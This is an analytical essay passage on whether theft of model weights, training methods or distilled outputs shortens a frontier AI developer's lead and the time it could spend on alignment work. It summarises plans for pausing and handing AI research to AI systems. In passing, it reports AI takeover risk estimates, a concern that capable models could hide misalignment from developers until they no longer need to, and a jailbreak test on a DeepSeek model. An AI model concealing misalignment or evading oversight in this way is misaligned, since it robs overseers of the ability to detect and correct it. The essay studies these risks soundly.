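# Does theft of AI secrets use up the time a leading developer could spend on safety?

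## The argument that stolen AI secrets cost safety

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) strategy hold that the theft of AI secrets makes advanced AI more dangerous, even if the thief does nothing reckless with them. They reason that a company well ahead of its rivals can slow down, test its models for longer and do more research on keeping them under control, but has less room to do so when a rival is close behind. On this view, espionage brings the rival closer and uses up time that would have gone to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, and the AI company Anthropic published its own version in May 2026.

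### Leads, secrets and security levels

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its lead over a rival is the time the rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the developer's current capability. A developer has a separate lead over each rival. For example, it might be seven months ahead of a foreign rival and two months ahead of a domestic one.

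Which of the two figures matters depends on which rivals would slow down when the leader does. The leader's usable lead is its lead over the nearest rival that would not slow down too. In the illustration, the usable lead is seven months if a law holds back both domestic companies, but two months if the domestic rival continues at full speed. A leader spends its lead when it goes slower than it could in order to do safety work, which lets rivals come closer.

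A thief can take two main kinds of secret. The first is model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough compute (chips and computing time) can run the model. The American research organisation RAND wrote in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that stolen weights would give an attacker the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them algorithmic insights and includes model designs, training recipes, data-cleaning methods and techniques for improving a model after its main training. A stolen weight file gives the thief one model that works at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief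 has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation. According to figures cited in the paper, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a year of progress was equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute.

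RAND's 2024 report also introduced the usual scale for rating how well a developer protects its secrets. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
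| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in its class. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard for the highest level, keeps the word "plausibly". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for methods, since a company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its methods only at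 level 2. Developers do not publish their levels, but a speaker at the research organisation FAR.AI guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. That would leave them open to the state attackers who matter most in the argument about leads.

### Aschenbrenner's version

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default, because nearly all the important methods now came from a few companies that had stopped publishing them. He estimated that if those companies kept their secrets, the methods could be as useful as having ten to a hundred times the compute. But he thought they were failing to do so, because thousands of people had access to the most important ideas with almost no vetting. He predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs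 to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026.

Aschenbrenner thought stolen weights mattered less in 2024 than they soon would. He most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher, a model that could develop better models. Such models might set off what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon far surpass people. A state that stole the weights at that moment could start its own explosion even if it had been well behind the day before, and "any lead the US had would vanish." The AI 2027 scenario later worked out this possibility in detail.

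Some people had told him that leaks were tolerable because American companies would stay just ahead anyway. He replies that staying just ahead is not enough, because a lead of one to two years means "a reasonable margin to get safety right", while a lead of one to two months means "no room at all". With the longer lead, the leader could take an extra six months during the explosion for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It could also direct its AI systems to defensive work after the invention of some new weapon, or give its leaders time to think. His companion essay, *The free world must prevail*, describes this as the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead, and adds that the leader could also move a large share of compute from improving capability to alignment research.

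If a developer stops for six months, a lead of 12 to 24 months shrinks to between six and 18 months, while a two-month lead becomes a four-month deficit. Aschenbrenner believes that no responsible government would accept falling behind like this, because AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, and that could bring a decisive military advantage. He also doubts that the two sides could agree to slow down together, because in a close race each side gains too much by breaking the agreement and knows that the other does too. A thief that took fewer precautions could also go through the intelligence explosion faster than the leader and overtake it.

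The ranges of one to two years and one to two months are judgements rather than measurements. They cover two clear extremes but not what happens in between, at seven months for example. The argument also treats the United States as a single competitor, although several American companies compete with one another. Finally, it assumes that states are in a contest, a framing that some critics reject.

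### Anthropic's version

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a similar argument to support restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that democracies with a clear lead "may be able to 'spend' a portion of that lead" on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether a reliable method of inspecting models existed before very powerful AI did. If the United States and China reached very powerful AI at the same time, he argued, any slowdown would be "essentially impossible". *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, called the time gained a buffer and also addressed domestic rivals, which Aschenbrenner's argument passes over. It proposed a common legal framework for the race between companies within democracies. Such a framework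 would make a lead over foreign rivals usable in the sense described above.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) puts this reasoning into two scenarios. The company estimated at the time that American models were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. In the first scenario, the American government tightens its controls and the lead grows to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, close to Aschenbrenner's safe range. In the second, the government does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

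Anthropic argues that a close race discourages care. If Chinese developers are close behind or level, companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to release models quickly, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence, Anthropic cites figures showing that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test using a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. These figures are about how careful the followers are, and do not show that a leader becomes less careful as a follower gets closer, which the argument depends on.

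In the paper, "theft" also has a different meaning. Aschenbrenner wrote about stolen files and know-how, while Anthropic writes mainly about smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese developers opened thousands of fraudulent accounts and harvested the answers of American models on a large scale. It calls this "systematic industrial espionage", though it also asks Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with the developers it wants to hold back. It is also still concerned about the theft of model weights. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei wrote later in 2026, calls for strong security standards to protect weights and for companies to work with the government against major attackers.

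The paper is more reserved than Amodei's own essays about how a long lead would be used. It says such a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI and a stronger position for talking to China about safety, but it does not promise that American companies would slow down.

### Two other reasons to guard AI secrets

People who argue for better security often cite two dangers besides the loss of time. The first is that a terrorist group or hostile state could use a capable stolen model to design weapons or attack computer networks. The second is that a thief, even one who means no harm, might run the model without the filters, monitoring and limits on what it can do that the original developer may have added. Aschenbrenner makes both points in a passage that he explicitly separates from competition between nations. Anthropic makes the related point that anyone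 can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download.

These dangers come from what the thief does with the model, while the argument about leads concerns what the leader does once it knows, or fears, that a rival is closer. Either problem can occur without the other. A terrorist group with a stolen model and a few rented chips may be very dangerous, but it cannot train a better model, so it shortens nobody's lead. A rival company that steals a training method may push the leader to hurry even if the rival never misuses what it stole. The risk of misuse can therefore be a good reason for security without showing that theft reduces the time a leader can spend on safety. Developers would still have a reason to protect their weights if the argument about time failed.

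### Five premises

The argument about time needs five things to be true.

1. A usable lead exists. Some developer is ahead of every rival that would keep going if it slowed down, and by enough months to do something useful.
2. Theft shortens that lead. The rival gets further with stolen weights or methods than it would have got in the same time through its own research, published work and the chips it can buy.
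3. A shorter lead means less safety work. The leader tests less, postpones research or releases sooner because a rival is closer.
4. The leader would have spent the lead on safety, and not on new products, profit or getting further ahead.
5. Security saves more time than it costs. Vetting, isolated computers and restricted access slow researchers down, and Aschenbrenner himself allows for measures that cost 10% of a company's speed.

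Aschenbrenner and Amodei write mostly about how a rival might catch up and how to stop it, and less about whether the leader would actually use its time for safety. Aschenbrenner writes of an "ability" to use the lead, and Amodei of what democracies "may be able to" do with it. If a developer would never have slowed down, the only safety work it can lose to theft is the routine testing it drops under pressure, which is a much smaller loss than six months of alignment research. Amodei's later statements do not settle this. In September 2026 CBS News quoted him calling the speed of AI progress a warning sign "that we need to slow down". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against a delay by the United States alone. This does not contradict the earlier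 essays, because a full pause is a bigger step than a slower pace, but it does not commit anyone to using a lead for safety.

Suppose the invented leader wants to spend three months on extra safety work and insists on staying at least one month ahead. If the law also slows its domestic rival, its usable lead is seven months and the work fits easily. If the foreign rival then steals enough to come four months closer, the usable lead falls to three months, and the leader has room for only two months of safety work, one less than it wanted. If the domestic rival instead carries on at full speed, the leader has room for only one month of safety work with or without the theft, because the domestic company is the nearest rival either way. Security measures can also reduce safety time. When the law slows the domestic rival, protection that prevents the theft but slows the leader by two months still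 leaves room for all three months of work. Protection that slows the leader by five months leaves room for only one, which is worse than allowing the theft.

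## What a developer can do with a lead

A leader can use up its lead quickly, by halting work on more capable models, or gradually, by slowing that work. If the rival makes one month of progress every month, as the leader would at full speed, then a leader that slows to a fraction s of full speed (0 is a halt) loses 1 − s months of its lead every month. A lead of L months then lasts L/(1 − s) months.

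The leading developer in this example is seven months ahead of its foreign rival. If the law also slows its domestic rival, the leader can spend all seven months on safety.

| Leader's speed | Time until the rival draws level | Progress the leader makes meanwhile | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a halt) | 7 months | None | 7 months |
| 1/2 | 14 months | 7 months' worth | 7 months |
| 3/4 | 28 months | 21 months' worth | 7 months |

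The delay is seven months in every row because the leader gives up 1 − s months of progress per month for L/(1 − s) months, which multiplies to L. Spreading the slowdown over a longer period adds no delay. It may add no safety work either. A leader that slows to half speed by moving half its staff and chips to safety does as much safety work in 14 months as it would in seven with all of them.

The choice between a halt and half speed still matters for other reasons. An experiment that takes a year fits into 14 months at half speed but not into a seven-month halt. But a halt lets researchers study one model throughout, while at half speed newer models keep replacing it. A real leader would probably also want to return to full speed before the rival caught up. To stay one month ahead, it could halt for six months or run at half speed for 12.

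The formula assumes the rival's speed stays the same whatever the leader does. A rival that copies the leader's work will slow down when the leader does, so the lead lasts longer than the formula predicts. Automated AI research can change the result in either direction. If the foreign rival's own AI systems triple its speed, it makes what would have been seven months of progress in about ten weeks. If only the leader's speed triples, the leader can drop back to the rival's pace and keep its whole lead.

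### Plans that budget the lead

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), compares several responses to misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. He orders them by how much political will each needs. Plans with more political support also have more time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time for safety work |
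|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its developers | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | No budgeted lead |
| E | Almost nobody | No budgeted lead |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his personal judgements, and the gap between them reflects more than the ten extra years under Plan A, because governments in that scenario also take the danger seriously and developers work more carefully. He nevertheless recommends focusing on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

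The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses similar labels. According to its *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the group first used Plans A to D in internal discussions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, described its version of Plan C in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Under this plan, the US government regulates its developers only as strictly as it can while keeping them ahead of China. Kokotajlo thinks this could slow AI development by no more than a few months.

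### The Plan C roadmap

The most detailed budget for a lead of this size is an alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and a co-author wrote to accompany the *AI 2040* scenario. The scenario describes a ten-year delay, but the roadmap covers Plan C, which allows far less time. The roadmap assumes that the leading company is one to 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, American or foreign, and that the company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover, though they lean towards pressing on.

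The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** AI systems are too weak to threaten a takeover or to transform safety research. This phase lasts until they speed up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold.
2. **Mitigation.** AI systems can now do a useful share of safety research. They are also capable enough that a system secretly working against its developers could do serious damage.
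3. **Pause.** The company stops raising its models' general capability and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and better at safety work.
4. **After the handoff.** AI systems take over the management of further AI development from people.

The handoff is the purpose of the pause. Another piece by Greenblatt, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, explains that after the handoff, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with dangers from outside the company, and make strategic decisions. He thinks it is safest to hand this work to models only slightly more capable than it requires.

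The pause therefore normally begins when the company has models that could take over both AI research and safety research, once people have aligned them and filled gaps in their skills. Waiting until then gives the company models that do more safety work per month, and lets researchers study systems closer to those they are worried about. The company might pause earlier because it could lose control of its models before they reach this level, but with so short a lead, Greenblatt and his co-author think it probably does better to accept some of that risk and save more time for preparing the handoff. A company with an unusually large lead has time for an early pause as well as a late one. It should continue past this level only in special cases, for example if it can reliably control smarter models and would get more safety research out of them.

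Most of the lead goes into the pause, but some must remain at the handoff, because the AI systems then have to build more capable successors while keeping each one aligned, and the precautions this takes may slow them down. If a less careful rival has already caught up, they must advance faster than it does or find some way to hold it back, such as a deal or regulation. The company therefore has reason to extend the pause if the models show signs of deceiving their developers, and to shorten it if a rival is close behind. A theft during the pause would force the company either to hand over to models it had examined less or to leave those models less time afterwards.

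Greenblatt and his co-author think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. A few months may not be enough for researchers to learn how large the risk is, let alone make it small. The company would also sometimes go ahead at substantial risk, because waiting would let a more reckless rival overtake it. Its methods for testing models might improve too slowly, or appear to work when they do not. The two also expect real companies to do worse than the plan. They think companies will probably raise capability past the point where they should pause, and will never decide on a handoff. Instead, people would lose track of the work as AI systems did more of it.

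### Moving fast first and slowing down later

The roadmap doesn't specify how fast a company should go before the pause. In 2025 Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, argued that a careful company within a few months of the frontier should at first go almost as fast as possible, in a world where AI could take over AI research within three years. Until AI systems speed up the labour of AI software research at least threefold, he would not let safety work slow the company by more than about 5%. He admits that the threefold threshold is fairly arbitrary, and he expects that such a gain in research labour might speed up overall AI progress only about one and a half times.

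Clymer thinks early speed gives a company resources it can later use for safety: AI systems that help with research, convincing demonstrations of danger, money, chips and influence with governments. He also thinks it adds little risk, because these early models probably cannot cause a catastrophe and rivals are unlikely to slow down just because one company does. The argument weakens as models become more capable. The danger grows, and the models' extra ability helps safety research less, because people cannot rely on the results without better safeguards.

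During the fast period, the company spends most of its safety budget preparing for later dangers. Clymer's priorities are warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and developing very strong security. Some security measures take years to prepare, but the political will to require them may arrive less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

The company's next step depends on its position. Clymer would always choose a pause agreed among developers if one were at all plausible. Otherwise, a company near the front should try to automate its research safely, and one that is clearly falling behind should stop competing and put everything into safety research and warnings. A company six months behind might have only a few months to do this before the leader's AI systems were improving too quickly for outsiders to influence.

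*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rejects any plan to wait and pause later. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities, so a developer that plans to pause at the last moment may miss it. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Another weakness of Clymer's plan is that it relies on a company being willing to slow down when the stakes are highest, after years of moving fast.

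Theft also does more damage if the developer pauses late. For several months the company would hold a model that could automate AI research, the kind Aschenbrenner most feared a rival would steal. The thief could continue from the same point without pausing.

### What fits into a few months

A pause of a few months is long enough to find and correct some faults in a model. In a proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers audit a model during its training, using several methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or until repeated failures show that they need another plan. The proposal does not require a general solution to alignment, so a developer could start on it at once and would benefit from each extra month. But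 a model may pass the audits without being safe.

Other work would take too long to finish during a lead. The roadmap discusses copying human minds into computers so that people could think fast enough to supervise advanced AI. It estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI systems doing much of the work and an enormous budget. A lead of one to 12 months is far too short for that, and Plan B's one to three years would probably be too short as well.

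How much safety research fits into a month also depends on how much of the work AI systems can do. The roadmap estimates that safety research would go about three times as fast, on average, while AI's speed-up of AI research labour rises from threefold to fifteenfold. Safety gains less from AI than other research does because its problems are less clearly defined and its answers are harder to check. One version of the estimate calculates the speed-up in safety research by raising the speed-up in AI research labour to the power of 0.6. A threefold speed-up in AI research labour then gives about 1.9 times as much safety research per month, and a fifteenfold speed-up gives about 5.1 times as much.

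Suppose the hypothetical leader halts for six months and keeps one month in reserve. It can then do safety research that would take nearly a year at today's pace with the lower speed-up, or about two and a half years with the higher one. If theft brings the rival four months closer, the leader loses about eight months' worth of research at the lower speed-up and about 20 months' worth at the higher one. The same theft therefore prevents more safety work when AI does more of the research. Clymer gives a more optimistic example, in which AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, producing more than six years of progress.

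These figures are guesses about systems that nobody had studied when the plans were written. They also count only labour, but more labour does not shorten a training run, and people must still read and understand the results to supervise the work. According to the roadmap, human understanding will eventually become the limit, after which smarter AI systems would not produce trustworthy safety research any faster.

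### How much time alignment needs

Aschenbrenner and Amodei thought a lead of one or two years could make a large difference to safety. Others have estimated that alignment requires much more time than that.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that three months was nowhere near enough time for alignment, which would probably take more than a year. He thought even a decade would probably be too short if people did all the research themselves. He argued that a capable model might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on waiting for failures and fixing them. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Aligned models may also take longer to build at every stage. He added that most large projects take more than three months. This is a fair reason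 not to be optimistic, but it does not show whether alignment would take two years or 20.

Kokotajlo is more hopeful about using AI systems as researchers, provided people can trust them. He finds it plausible that a billion of them, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the remaining problems in a few years if developers first had time to get them to about the level of human experts and make sure they were honest. But building trustworthy AI researchers is itself an alignment problem that someone has to solve first.

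The delay in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* follows from this view. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal rests on the belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The project puts the chance that something like this plan will happen at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

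Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a longer pause. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and their proposed agreement could last for decades. They would consider lifting it once alignment research had a record of solving its problems over many years, so a lead of one or two years would be too short. They also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, which would remain problems even if alignment turned out to be easy. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

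Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work, but would not rely on it. The first AI systems able to do the research may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and systems that are capable enough may be too dangerous to build before it is solved. In either case, developers would need either AI systems that were already aligned or a way to get honest work out of systems that were not.

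Geoffrey Irving, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Resolution, is less pessimistic. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. On this view, a developer might do enough safety work in a year and still be unable to show that it was enough.

How much a month lost to theft matters depends on which of these people is right. In the illustration, theft cuts the halt from six months to two, with one month in reserve either way. If the safety work takes two months, the leader can still finish despite the theft. If it takes five months, the theft prevents the leader from finishing. If it takes ten years, the leader runs out of time with or without the theft, and only an agreement that also binds the rival can provide enough time.

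Losing time can matter even if that time would not have been enough to solve alignment, because partial progress can still lower the risk. Scher and colleagues expect a five-year pause to lower the risk even if it doesn't produce a solution, and the same may be true of a few months spent correcting faults in a model. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires only that extra months make AI noticeably safer. This is a weaker claim than that one or two years would be enough to solve alignment, but no measurement supports it.

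## How theft shortens a lead

The safety time a leader loses to a theft depends on how much further the rival catches up than it would have without the theft. A rival can take a leader's work by copying model weights, learning unpublished methods or distilling the leader's models. These routes save the rival different amounts of time, and a shortage of chips slows it down on all three.

### Stolen weights

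A rival that steals a weight file skips the research and the training run that produced it. Once the stolen model is running, the rival is where the leader was when it finished that model. If the leader finished the model a months ago and the rival needs d months to extract the file and put the model to work, the new lead is a + d months, or the old lead of L months if that is shorter.

Suppose the foreign rival in the illustration is seven months behind. It steals a model that the leader finished two months ago and takes one month to get it running, which cuts the lead from seven months to three. If the model had been six months old, the rival would have gained nothing from the theft, because it would have reached the same level on its own in the month it spent getting the stolen copy running.

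The formula assumes that the leader keeps making progress while the thief works. If the leader has paused development and a rival copies its newest model, the lead falls to zero as soon as the copy runs.

Stealing weights moves the rival forward once, and it then advances at its own pace. If it matches the leader's pace, it stays three months behind. If it moves at half that pace, it loses half a month every month, and after eight months it is again seven months' worth of progress behind. A rival with no research ability could still keep fairly close by repeating such a theft every six months, which would leave it between three and nine months behind. The weights may also help the rival's own research a little, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

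Chips limit what the thief can do with the model. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies. This hardly matters for a few important tasks, but it matters a great deal for serving millions of customers or running thousands of AI researchers. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, but that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in model intelligence. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

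Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services knows how often weights leak. Mahmood cites interviews in which employees of American developers said they believed that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. This is not documented, but if it is correct, theft has already shortened today's leads, and better security would lengthen them.

China's motives are also less obvious than the argument about leads suggests. Lohn (2026) calls them mixed in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US government commission on China. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while Chinese companies want the widest reach and offer free models that are good enough for many uses. As of April 2026, China had not even bought the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. But Lohn also thinks the reasons for theft are growing,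 because the best models now give an advantage in computer security and Anthropic had kept one of them, Mythos, from the public. Since outsiders can't test an unreleased model, a state that wants to know what it can do has to steal it.

### Stolen methods

RAND cites a threefold yearly gain from better methods, which allows a rough estimate of how much stolen methods help a rival. Stealing t years of progress in methods is like multiplying the rival's compute by 3 to the power of t. For six months of progress, the factor is about 1.7, the square root of three.

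Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite evidence that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. Together with the threefold yearly gain from better methods, this makes effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by how well the developer uses them) grow about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold gain is equivalent to about 2.4 months of lead.

| Methods stolen | Equivalent increase in compute | Time the frontier needs for the same gain |
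|---|---|---|
| 3 months' worth | 1.3 times | 1.2 months |
| 6 months' worth | 1.7 times | 2.4 months |
| 12 months' worth | 3 times | 4.9 months |
| 25 months' worth | 10 times | 10 months |

A rival that is seven months behind and steals six months' worth of methods therefore narrows the gap by about 2.4 months, compared with four months in the example of stolen weights. This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes the rival had discovered none of those methods itself.

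In the last row of the table, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would need methods about 2.1 years ahead of the leader's to make up for the shortage. By stealing everything the leader knows, it could at best match the leader's methods, and it would still have only a tenth of the chips. The table's figures are averages for language models between 2012 and 2023, and a single method may be worth far more or far less.

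Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what the damage from a theft depends on, though they do not estimate it for any particular theft. One factor is the stolen method's shelf life, which ends when others discover the same method or a better one replaces it. The advantage can last from a few weeks to years. Their example of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary that learned of it before publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, although the method alone would not have given it a usable model.

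Methods are also easier to steal continuously than weights are. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that a frontier model's weights fill about two terabytes on data-centre servers, while the most useful secrets from a month of research would fit into ten kilobytes, or a few pages of text. He estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He counts a company's secrets as secure only if no more than one of those ten kilobytes leaks. A rival with a well-placed source could stay within a month or so of the leader's ideas, and most of the remaining lead would come from chips, data and engineering skill.

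The skill of a company's staff is hard to steal. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines are difficult to build even from stolen designs, and they need engineers with decades of experience to keep them running. He expects this barrier to weaken because companies are now writing down how their staff work so that AI systems can use the information, and a thief can copy those records.

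At least one theft of AI methods has been proven in court. Mahmood reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023. Ding had boasted of knowing Google's large computing platform and had written that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The case proves that Ding took the secrets and meant to use them in China, but not that the theft helped any Chinese developer catch up by even a month.

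### Distillation

A rival can distil a model using only its answers, without access to the leader's files. The method is common in AI research and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing ones. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. Whether distillation is legal does not change how much it shortens the lead.

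AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly.

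Distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and the rival still needs chips to train and run its own model. Distillation also works only on models the rival can access. If the invented leader releases a model one month after finishing it, and the foreign rival needs three months to gather answers and train on them, the rival will be at least four months behind in the skills it copies this way. A leader that keeps its best model private for longer protects more of its lead. The researchers in Shanghai warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

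People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and American officials attribute the most to it. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens their development times, though the advisory does not give a figure in months.

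The advisory is more useful for showing that copying took place than for measuring its effect. It links particular American models to particular Chinese ones, for example Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3. But it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 first came out, so material from it can only have gone into later versions.

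Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood thinks distillation explains this better than independent research would. In his account, Chinese developers distil each new American model and then release their own. Without distillation, he argues, the American lead "might be far larger than seven months".

A steady lag between Chinese and American developers is weak evidence that copying shortens the American lead. The same lag would appear if Chinese developers did all their own research at the same pace as the Americans but had started a few months later, or if they mostly learned from published work. A better test would be whether the lag grows when American companies block most of the copying or hold back a model for a long time.

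Reuters's sources also disagreed about why the gap had narrowed. A US official familiar with July talks between the two governments said that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the first supports tighter controls and the second gives Chinese engineers more credit.

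These factors are hard to separate in DeepSeek's case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models as an example of better methods, including distillation, making up for fewer chips. The models came close to leading American models on several tests with reportedly about a tenth of the compute. The three agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it took from American models. The figure also covers only the final training run, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying, its own ideas and its chips.

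Ideas and models also move from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This does less to extend their lead, because a developer gains little by copying a model weaker than its own.

### Why theft costs more when AI does the research

Today a stolen model mostly gives a rival a better product and a better starting point. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a stolen model also speeds up the rival's research. Dean notes that a lead in models that can do this work can compound, because the leader's better model speeds up its research, which produces a still better model. Theft gives the rival a share of these gains, which would otherwise have widened the lead.

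Suppose, in the earlier example, that the leader's AI systems have tripled its speed for six months while the foreign rival still works at the old pace. The leader has made 18 months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival six, so the gap has grown from seven months to 19. The rival now steals a two-month-old model and again needs one month to get it running. Without the theft, it would have been 21 months behind by then.

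With the stolen model, the rival lacks only the leader's last three months of work, which equal nine months of ordinary progress. If the model triples the rival's speed too, the rival can make that progress in three months. The theft has then cut the lead from 21 months to three, a loss of 18 months instead of four. If a chip shortage limits the rival to one and a half times its previous speed, it needs six months, and the leader has still lost 15.

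A shortage of chips may slow the rival more in experiments than in running the model. In AI 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its AI researcher and 25% for experiments. A rival with half as much compute could run as many copies with 12% of it. It would need another 50% to match the experiments, which would leave much less for everything else.

Automation also makes the timing of a theft matter more. A spy service that expects to succeed only once has a reason to wait until the leader has a model that can do research, as long as the leader doesn't improve its security first.

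### The theft in AI 2027

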